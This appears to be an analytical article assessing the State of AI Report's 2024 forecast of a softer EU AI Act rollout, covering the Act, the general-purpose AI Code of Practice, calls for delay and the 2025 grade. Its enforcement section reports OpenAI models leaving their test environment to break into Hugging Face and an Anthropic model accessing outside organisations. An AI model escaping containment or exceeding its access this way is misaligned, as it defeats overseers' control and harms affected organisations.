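# The State of AI Report's 2024 forecast of a softer EU AI Act rollout

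## The 2024 forecast and the law it was about

The State of AI Report has appeared every year since 2018. Each edition reviews a year of artificial intelligence research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Benaich and Chalmers's *State of AI Report* (2024), published on 10 October 2024, lists its ten predictions on slide 205. The fourth is about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence: "Early EU AI Act implementation ends up softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they've ..." The slide gives no explanation or probability.

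Nathan Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Alex Chalmers worked for the same firm and had earlier advised big technology companies, start-ups and investors on policy. Near the end of the edition, they declare conflicts of interest because they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, remarked in *A Year of Contending Forces* that they looked at AI "from the point of view of investors". Investors in AI companies would mostly welcome lighter rules, so the two authors had reason to want this forecast to come true. That is a reason to check the outcome against a standard they did not choose, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

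They also grade the predictions. The State of AI Report promises in its grading rules to make predictions that a reader can check within about a year: "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The next edition marks each one a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial means that the direction was right but a specific condition failed, and it counts as half a hit in one of the two published accuracy figures. The same page advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers gave five of the ten predictions from 2023 a yes, three a no and two a tilde. One tilde went to the prediction that a generative AI media company would face investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time". That grade supports the advice to be suspicious, because the definition of a partial doesn't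 cover an event that has not happened. The AI Act forecast later received a partial too, according to the scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*.

### The AI Act as enacted

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft of the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt EU legislation together. They reached an informal deal in December 2023, and European Sources Online dates their formal votes to 13 March and 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. When Benaich and Chalmers published their forecast ten weeks later, no company yet had to comply with any of the Act's duties.

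In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. The Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys or lifts, with stricter requirements for systems that pose greater risks.

The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans. The 2024 text listed eight, including social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Many of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may still use live facial recognition in public places in some circumstances.

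High-risk systems rank below the banned ones and take up most of the law. Some are part of products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and cars. Others are used in sensitive fields listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that develops it) must set up risk management, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Providers that follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies, are legally presumed to comply. Those bodies were still writing the standards when the Act passed.

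A lighter tier covers systems that could mislead people. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and providers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Most AI software falls outside these tiers and gets no new requirements.

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks and have their own chapter in the Act. The Commission's 2021 draft did not mention them, and the EU added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A tier based on intended use fits them badly because they have no single intended use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes them as the basis for a range of downstream systems. All providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must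 also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but open-source providers are exempt from these last two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *The European Union AI Act*, from the think tank Bruegel, cited an estimate of 2×10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, twice the threshold, and 8×10^23 for Meta's Llama 2, less than a tenth of it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act called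 for a voluntary code of practice by 2 May 2025 that providers could follow to demonstrate compliance with these duties.

Each member state's authorities enforce the Act for AI systems on their own market, while the Commission, through its new AI Office, directly supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Zach Meyers, in the Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*, called the arrangement "a bewildering combination of authorities" and warned that countries might apply the law differently.

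The Act sets maximum fines but no minimum. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. For small firms, the lower of the two figures applies in each case. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. Only the Commission can impose this fine.

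Article 113 staggered the start dates of these provisions over two and a half years. The table gives the dates as they stood in 2024, before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; general provisions, including a duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; EU and national governance bodies; penalties, except fines on model providers |
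| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest: high-risk systems under Annex III, transparency duties, fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I; deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

The legislators built a slow start into the Act, which matters for judging the forecast. The bans applied from February 2025, but the penalties chapter did not apply until August, so for six months there was no fine under the Act for breaking them. Providers of new general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. Providers of older models had two years to comply. High-risk systems already in use before August 2026 were exempt from the new duties unless their design changed significantly, though those meant for public authorities had to comply by 2030. The absence of fines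 on model providers in the year after October 2024 therefore followed from the law as written.

### What the forecasters saw in 2024

Two slides of the 2024 edition deal with the Act, and both suggest where the forecast came from. On the first, slide 156, Benaich and Chalmers wrote that the law passed after "frantic last-minute lobbying". France and Germany had campaigned to weaken it and had won a tiered regime for general-purpose models. Negotiators had also cut back the proposed ban on facial recognition to let police use it. Benaich and Chalmers noted that enforcement would come in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. They wrote that companies were worried about the law, but that it needed so much consultation and secondary legislation that industry still had time to shape the details if it engaged constructively.

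In the enacted text, the additional rules apply to models with systemic risk, wherever anyone deploys them. Benaich and Chalmers incorrectly say on that slide that the rules apply to models deployed "in a sensitive environment". More importantly, the Franco-German changes were already in the text by the time of the forecast, so they can't count towards its coming true. They are still decent evidence for the prediction, because they show that governments were willing to soften the Act.

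Slide 157 is about American companies holding products back from Europe. Anthropic had not opened its Claude models to European users until May 2024, Meta was refusing to offer its multimodal models (ones that handle images as well as text) to European customers, and Apple had delayed its Apple Intelligence features. The State of AI Report attributed the labs' difficulties to a combination of the AI Act and the EU's older data protection law. The examples are only loosely related to the AI Act. Claude became available in Europe before the Act was in force, and Apple's complaint, as the slide explains, concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The slide does show friction between American firms and EU digital rules in general, and a politician under pressure from those firms might not distinguish carefully between the rules.

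Benaich (2024) was blunter when announcing the edition in *State of AI Report 2024*, writing of "a growing sense of buyers' remorse on the continent" over the Act. That is close to the second half of the forecast, but it describes the present.

On 9 September 2024 the European Commission released a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked for it a year earlier, according to the Commission's page *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi warned of a slow and agonising decline. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*, puts the extra investment he called for at €750–800 billion a year, about 4–5% of the EU's GDP. Regulation was a smaller part of his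 argument, but it drew attention at once. *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024), from the Italian news agency ANSA, carried the line "AI Act questioned" under its headline. The technology think tank ITIF went further in *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), and read Draghi as arguing for more flexible AI rules.

Von der Leyen, newly reappointed, said Draghi's work had informed her political guidelines for 2024–2029, and she told each of her commissioners to cut red tape. Meyers, writing a few weeks after the forecast, called the AI Act the first big test of that promise. But he mostly advised making the rules clearer, through quick guidelines, consistent national authorities, and a code of practice that stuck to what the Act required. The Commission could follow all of this advice without reducing any of the Act's obligations.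 Meyers also pointed out that American firms are more likely than European ones to name business regulation as a barrier to investment, which fits poorly with the claim that Europe is over-regulated.

### Four things to check

Under the State of AI Report's own rule, a prediction should have an event, a threshold and a deadline. The AI Act forecast has only the deadline, which comes from the slide's title. The first two predictions on the list are more specific. The first specifies an investment of at least $10 billion, and the second gives the App Store's top 100 as an example of going viral. The AI Act forecast gives no minimum amount of softening and no baseline to measure it from. A reader can still split the forecast into four parts and test each one.

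"Early" is the easiest term to interpret. The forecast covered the twelve months after 10 October 2024, which include two of the dates in the table, 2 February and 2 August 2025. Early implementation therefore means the bans, the first duties for general-purpose models, the creation of authorities, and the guidance and standards that officials were preparing for later stages. The high-risk duties fell outside this period. A decision to postpone them would arguably count if made within it, since preparing for them was part of early implementation, but a postponement after October 2025 would come too late.

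A "softer" rollout could mean that legislators delay a date or delete a duty, or that officials interpret a duty leniently in guidelines or let a breach pass. The EU's Official Journal publishes delays and deletions, but leniency is harder to see, especially in a year when the Act gave the authorities few powers to punish anyone.

The slide does not say whose expectations "than anticipated" refers to. The most useful baseline is probably the Act itself, with the duties and timetable of June 2024, because it was public before the forecast and doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. By this measure, a later deadline or a lighter duty would count as softening, but staged deadlines and a voluntary code would not, because both were in the text from the start. This baseline misses leniency wherever the law left officials a choice.

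The remaining part of the forecast is the cause. Lawmakers had to worry that they had overreached, and the softening had to follow that worry, presumably because of it. Strictly, the lawmakers are the Parliament and the Council, whereas the Commission and the national authorities do most of the implementing. The forecast therefore requires evidence of regret among the people who passed the law, or at least among the commissioners who proposed it, and some sign that this regret changed what the implementers did. Other causes could produce the same delay. Bruegel expected the AI Office to have limited resources and to need time to get up to speed. Meyers thought the April 2025 target for the standards was unrealistic, and feared American retaliation under Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election. A delay caused by late standards would not bear out the forecast, though it would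 look much like one caused by regret.

The rollout could also be measured against what people expected in 2024, though those expectations differed. Bruegel counted more than a dozen implementing acts and guidelines still to come, and thought they might expand or tighten the rules. By that baseline, a year in which the Commission left the rules as they were could count as soft. Companies that feared the worst would have found almost any outcome softer than they expected, so by their baseline the forecast could hardly fail. Benaich and Chalmers's own slide provides a stricter test. They already expected industry to help shape the details, and therefore some accommodation, so the rollout would have had to be softer than that.

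## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

Legislators had already fixed the wording and dates of most rules that took effect in the Act's first year, but the Act called for a Code of Practice that others would write. Independent experts wrote it during the forecast window, and model providers began to apply it before the window closed. If officials wanted to be lenient with companies without changing the law, the Code was an obvious place to do it.

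### Why the Act provides for a code

The Act describes the duties of model providers in broad terms. For example, a provider whose model carries systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act doesn't list the tests to run or set an acceptable level of risk. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that the broad wording was meant to keep the rules from becoming obsolete as the technology changed. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but that can take them years, and the duties were due to begin in August 2025. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that providers can rely on until harmonised standards exist.

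The duties in Articles 53 to 55 bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how a provider shows that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking that signatories keep to the Code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it leaves out, and any signatory can withdraw at any time.

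*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented on the text. The first of its four versions appeared in November 2024, the third in March 2025 and the final one on 10 July 2025.

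The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, so the Code was almost ten weeks late. If anything, the delay made things harder for providers, whose duties still began on 2 August. They had 23 days to study the final text and decide whether to sign.

Some of the content did become weaker during drafting, most clearly on whistleblowing. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts included whistleblower provisions, while the final text refers only to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably doesn't protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. The chairs of the safety chapter also saw a gap. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel, which it has since done.

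The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also abandons key performance indicators, which are measures for checking whether a company is keeping a commitment, and says not to expect any in the final version. It sharpens the reporting commitments instead. This looks like a modest softening, since the AI Office would receive better reports but have no agreed standard for judging them.

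The first draft's proposal for external testing survived into the final Code. It was the main news in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, and Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) still called it controversial when the final text came out. Under the final rule, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if its model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could prove generous, depending on what the AI Office accepts as reasonable.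 But Article 55 of the Act requires testing without specifying that outsiders must do any of it, so the Code is arguably stricter than the law on this point.

The safety chapter's two main documents also lasted from the first draft to the last. One is a framework setting out how a company manages risk in general, and the other is a report on each model.

It is harder to say who obtained which change, because the chairs' statement did not link any change to a particular group. It credited feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The chairs were not lawmakers, and they showed little sign of thinking that the EU had overreached. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. So even if the weaker passages count as softening, they are poor evidence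 for the cause that Benaich and Chalmers predicted.

### What the final text requires

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter applies to all signatories except those whose models are open-source and carry no systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory fills in a standard form for each model, with details including its size, training data, energy use and intended uses. The signatory updates the form when the model changes, keeps it for at least ten years after the model's release, and shows it to the AI Office on request. It also has 14 days to give companies that build on the model the information they need.

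The copyright chapter applies to all general-purpose models. When signatories collect training data from the web, they must not bypass paywalls, and they must respect machine-readable signals that reserve a site owner's rights. They must also exclude sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers, take technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and handle complaints from rights holders. A company that does all this can still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

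The safety and security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose a company has trained a model with 3×10^25 operations, three times the Act's threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and hopes to release the model on 10 April. If it has signed the Code, it takes the following steps.

1. **Framework.** The company adopts a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, which here means by 27 March. The AI Office must get an unredacted copy within five business days. In the Framework, the company divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards that each tier would need. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached.
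2. **Risks.** The company identifies the systemic risks that the model poses. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. It writes scenarios for each risk, runs state-of-the-art tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators take part unless an exemption applies.
3. **Decision.** The company compares the results with its tiers, and leaves a safety margin in case the tests have understated the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.
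4. **Report.** If the risk is acceptable, the company writes a Model Report. It explains why the risk is acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to go ahead. The report must exist before release, though Soder and Prović describe companies as submitting it at release or shortly afterwards.

The company must also protect the model against theft throughout, and keep monitoring it after release. It must report any serious incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days.

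The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them, and it doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release the model. This is lighter than licensing, but the Act never provided for licensing of models, so the Code did not soften the law in this respect.

The number of companies covered was less settled. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to 5–15 providers at a time. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the compute threshold at about 33 in July 2025, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds within a few years. The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models. Either change would lighten the burden on some firms, though the chairs argued for it because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced capabilities.

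On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines for model providers that address other questions of scope. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so most firms that adapt existing models avoid a provider's obligations. The Act left the Commission to set both thresholds, so the guidelines are lenient towards small firms but not clearly lighter than the law.

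### Who signed

The Commission confirmed the Code as an adequate compliance tool on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* at one stage listed 28 full signatories, and the Commission later listed 21. None of the eight that disappeared from the list is a leading model developer.

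Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety". xAI objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation, and described the copyright provisions as overreach. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed.

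The companies that signed had practical reasons. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta and xAI had an interest in calling the Code too strict, so their complaints don't prove that it was, but they do suggest that the drafters had not simply given the industry what it wanted.

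### A year of duties without enforcement

For a year from August 2025, the Commission could not fine model providers, and the AI Office could not formally demand documents, inspect a model or order a recall. Both limits were part of the 2024 law, but the Commission also added one concession of its own.

| Feature of the rollout | Origin |
|---|---|
| A voluntary code as one way to show compliance | The Act, Article 56 |
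| No enforcement against model providers until 2 August 2026 | The Act, Article 113 |
| Extra time for older models, until 2 August 2027 | The Act, Article 111 |
| Leniency for signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code | The Commission, July 2025 |

Verfassungsblog described the concession as an informal one-year grace period. It quoted the Commission as promising that if signatories had not put every measure in place immediately, the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The wording is weaker in the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says the AI Office "will not necessarily" treat such signatories as having broken their commitments and will assume they are acting in good faith.

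This is the best example of softer implementation in the Code's history, since it appears nowhere in the Act and falls within the forecast window. But it had little practical effect, because the AI Office could not have punished these companies during that year even without it. It may have mattered more as a signal. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative.

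### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers began on schedule on 2 August 2026, even though the EU had by then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the four main powers. The Commission can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments.

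Staffing was a weak point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), but the chairs had called for a safety unit of 100.

The powers arrived around the time OpenAI confirmed, in July, that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, which suggests he does not think the Act went too far.

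The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected these models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

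OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them as an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

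*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. They disagree because the models escaped during testing. The Code is clearer than the Act on this point, because its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risks during development as well as after release. Both companies have signed it.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They argued that the most demanding duties still depended on what companies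 declared about themselves. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a fine against a model provider under the Act, or of an order to restrict or withdraw a model.

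## Calls to stop the clock and the 2025 grade

While the experts were finishing the Code, governments and companies began asking the EU to postpone the Act itself, under the slogan "stop the clock". The EU had recently passed a law delaying its sustainability rules for companies, and Out-Law News (2025) reported that the Polish government had drafted proposals that could do the same for the AI Act. The Commission could propose such a delay, but the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it.

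### Who asked for a delay

The EU's telecoms ministers discussed the idea on 5 June 2025. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Virkkunen told them that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Jan Kavalirek, the Czech deputy minister for industry, wanted a two-year delay for every part that did not yet apply. That would have included the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect eight weeks later. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but opposed any pause.

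The best-known critic was Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister. In February he said that Europe risked becoming a "museum" unless it softened its curbs on AI (Newsio, *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI*, 2025). In June he told the Swedish parliament that the Act was an example of "confusing" EU regulation because it was taking effect without common standards. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise a pause with the other EU leaders that week. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) called him the first head of government to ask for a pause. He repeated the request in a July letter to von der Leyen, which MLex later obtained (*Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package*, 2025).

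Businesses soon made similar calls. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish healthcare company Kry, began drafting a letter soon after Kristersson spoke out, and dozens of start-ups and investors signed it, according to BeBeez. In early July, about 50 larger companies and industry groups sent von der Leyen a separate letter. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral among the signatories. The signatories asked for a two-year pause on both the model duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due a year later, to give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules further. Although Mistral had asked for a pause, it was willing to start without one and was among the first to sign the Code a few weeks later.

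On 4 July 2025, the Commission refused to delay the AI Act's deadlines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," and also ruled out a pause. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he explained that the Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and that the Commission had to enforce them.

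He was more accommodating in the rest of his answer, saying the Commission could discuss when signatories would have to implement the Code. Later that month, the Commission announced leniency towards signatories, which was a grace period of sorts. He also pointed to a package of simplifications planned for later in the year. When a journalist reminded him that Virkkunen had promised to decide the following month whether to propose a pause, he did not deny it. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* gave late August as her deadline for that decision, but the Commission did not propose a pause until November.

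On 16 September, a year after his report on competitiveness, Draghi (2025) called the Act a source of uncertainty in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* and proposed pausing the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and he thought the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. But he also wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by the risks they had demonstrated, which would go well beyond a pause because the Act's high-risk duties apply before a product goes on sale.

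### The case against delay

On 9 July, in EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 organisations, experts and academics urged the Commission to enforce the Act in full and not to delay or reopen it. The signatories included EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and the consumer organisation BEUC (Kroet, 2025). They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

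EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025) argues that officials had been slow to implement the law and that opponents were now using that slowness as a "Trojan horse" to weaken it. This is a fair point about the missing standards, since companies had no part in setting the Act's timetable but some stood to gain from its failure. But it doesn't help a small company that has to comply without standards.

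Some people in the Parliament had practical objections. Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German member Axel Voss, told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to abandon its plans at the first sign of opposition. He said Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still wanted regulators to implement the law as well as they could, because uncertainty was also doing damage. Virkkunen agreed that uncertainty was harmful and said it had already made companies less willing to engage.

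Even before the campaign for delay, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act feared that it would be diluted and do too little. In March 2025, in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected that the draft Code made it voluntary for providers of the most capable models to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this was "never the intention" of the final agreement.

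### Too strict or too early

Most of the officials who asked for a delay in 2025 cited readiness, not the overreach that the forecast gave as the reason for a softer rollout. Virkkunen made postponement conditional on standards and guidelines being late. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative in the European Parliament, set the same condition in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. Denmark, which held the Council's rotating presidency, was still pressing for a pause on 10 October. In Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said of companies without standards to follow: "if they can't comply, what's the point?" A journalist at the July briefing said the standards were not due until summer 2026, which would have left companies a few weeks at most to apply them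 before the high-risk duties began.

Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's 2021 draft, expressed the clearest regret. In a September 2025 interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he proposed to "stop it and undo what already applies", or else change it substantially. He doubted whether the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all, and blamed the haste that followed ChatGPT's release. He had no vote on the law, however. The blog's writer, who also thought the Act was a mistake, complained that Europe had "done nothing to correct these errors" because legislators and officials were reluctant to admit them. That is nearly the opposite of the softer rollout the report forecast, which the writer would have welcomed.

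Kristersson and Draghi are harder to classify. Kristersson objected to the strictness of the rules in February and to the missing standards in June. Draghi wanted the high-risk rules to be proportionate, but he asked for time to find out what was wrong with them. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025) counts some member states among critics who complained of overreach, heavy burdens, unclear rules or missing tools, but it does not separate these complaints.

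American pressure is another possible cause. Biometric Update quoted a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that cited "direct requests from the U.S. government" for a pause. EDRi also thought that the Trump administration was giving technology lobbyists more influence. If the EU gave way to this pressure, it may have done so without regretting the law itself.

Public statements may understate the regret. A minister can more easily blame late standards than call the law a mistake, and the companies asked for simplification in the same letter as delay. Still, Kristersson is the only national leader here who plainly called for softer AI rules, and he did so in February, before the campaign began. A generous definition of overreach could include an unrealistic timetable, and so many more officials, but that stretches the meaning of the word.

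### What had changed by October 2025

By 9 October 2025 the EU had not changed any date in the Act. *AI Governance in 2025* (Patel, 2026) records that the two sets of duties due during the forecast window began on time. The bodies meant to support or enforce them did less well.

| Due | Requirement | Position on 9 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans and staff training in AI | Began on time |
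| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice | Finished almost ten weeks late |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Began on time |
| 2 August 2025 | National authorities | Late in most member states |
| 2 August 2026 | Most high-risk duties | Date unchanged |

Each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Benaich's essay launching the new edition (Air Street Press, 2025) put the number of compliant states at three. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities in law by the deadline. A week before it, 21 of the 27 states had not sent a bill to parliament, and 13 had not announced their choice. Italy passed its law soon after the deadline, which would bring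 the total to three, though Benaich's essay does not name the countries. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) instead counted the states that had notified the Commission of an authority, and found seven on 3 September, not including Denmark.

Fines for breaking the bans became available on 2 August, but in countries that still had no authority, it was unclear who could impose them. In this respect, the rollout was softer than the Act's timetable provided for.

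But the reasons Pinto gives have little to do with regret. French officials could not settle which agencies would get which powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining its bill, and an early election slowed Germany down. Germany's later draft law is a partial exception. It left out the data protection authorities, who complained that one stated reason was to remove supposed barriers to innovation. That suggests Germany preferred a more business-friendly regulator. Of the 14 countries whose plans Pinto could examine, five excluded these authorities and nine gave them a role.

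The EU's response to Hungary may be an example of leniency. In March 2025 Hungary passed amendments allowing live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. EDRi considers this a breach of the Act's limits and criticised the EU for not intervening. Fines under the Act were not yet available, but the Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law. The Commission's guidelines on the bans, however, show no sign of an attempt to narrow the law. EDRi thought they generally protected fundamental rights and credited them with closing a loophole on national security.

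### The partial grade

*State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), published on 9 October, one day short of a year after the forecast, reviews the previous year's predictions on slide 10. It gives the forecast of a softer EU AI Act rollout a partial grade, citing "Commission phasing obligations, leaning on a voluntary GPAI Code first."

This is a poor reason, because the phasing and the Code were both in the law before the forecast. *The AI Act* (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024) had summarised the transition periods in August 2024, and Benaich and Chalmers had mentioned the phasing themselves. The phasing and the Code would show a softer rollout than anticipated only if the forecasters had expected something harsher than the law.

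The scorecard's reason also doesn't mention worried lawmakers or identify which condition failed, although a partial grade is supposed to mean that one did. The explanation for the other partial grade from 2024 is clearer. Benaich and Chalmers had predicted that a state would invest at least $10 billion in a large American AI lab and prompt a national security review, but according to the scorecard, the deals were infrastructure partnerships rather than investments in labs.

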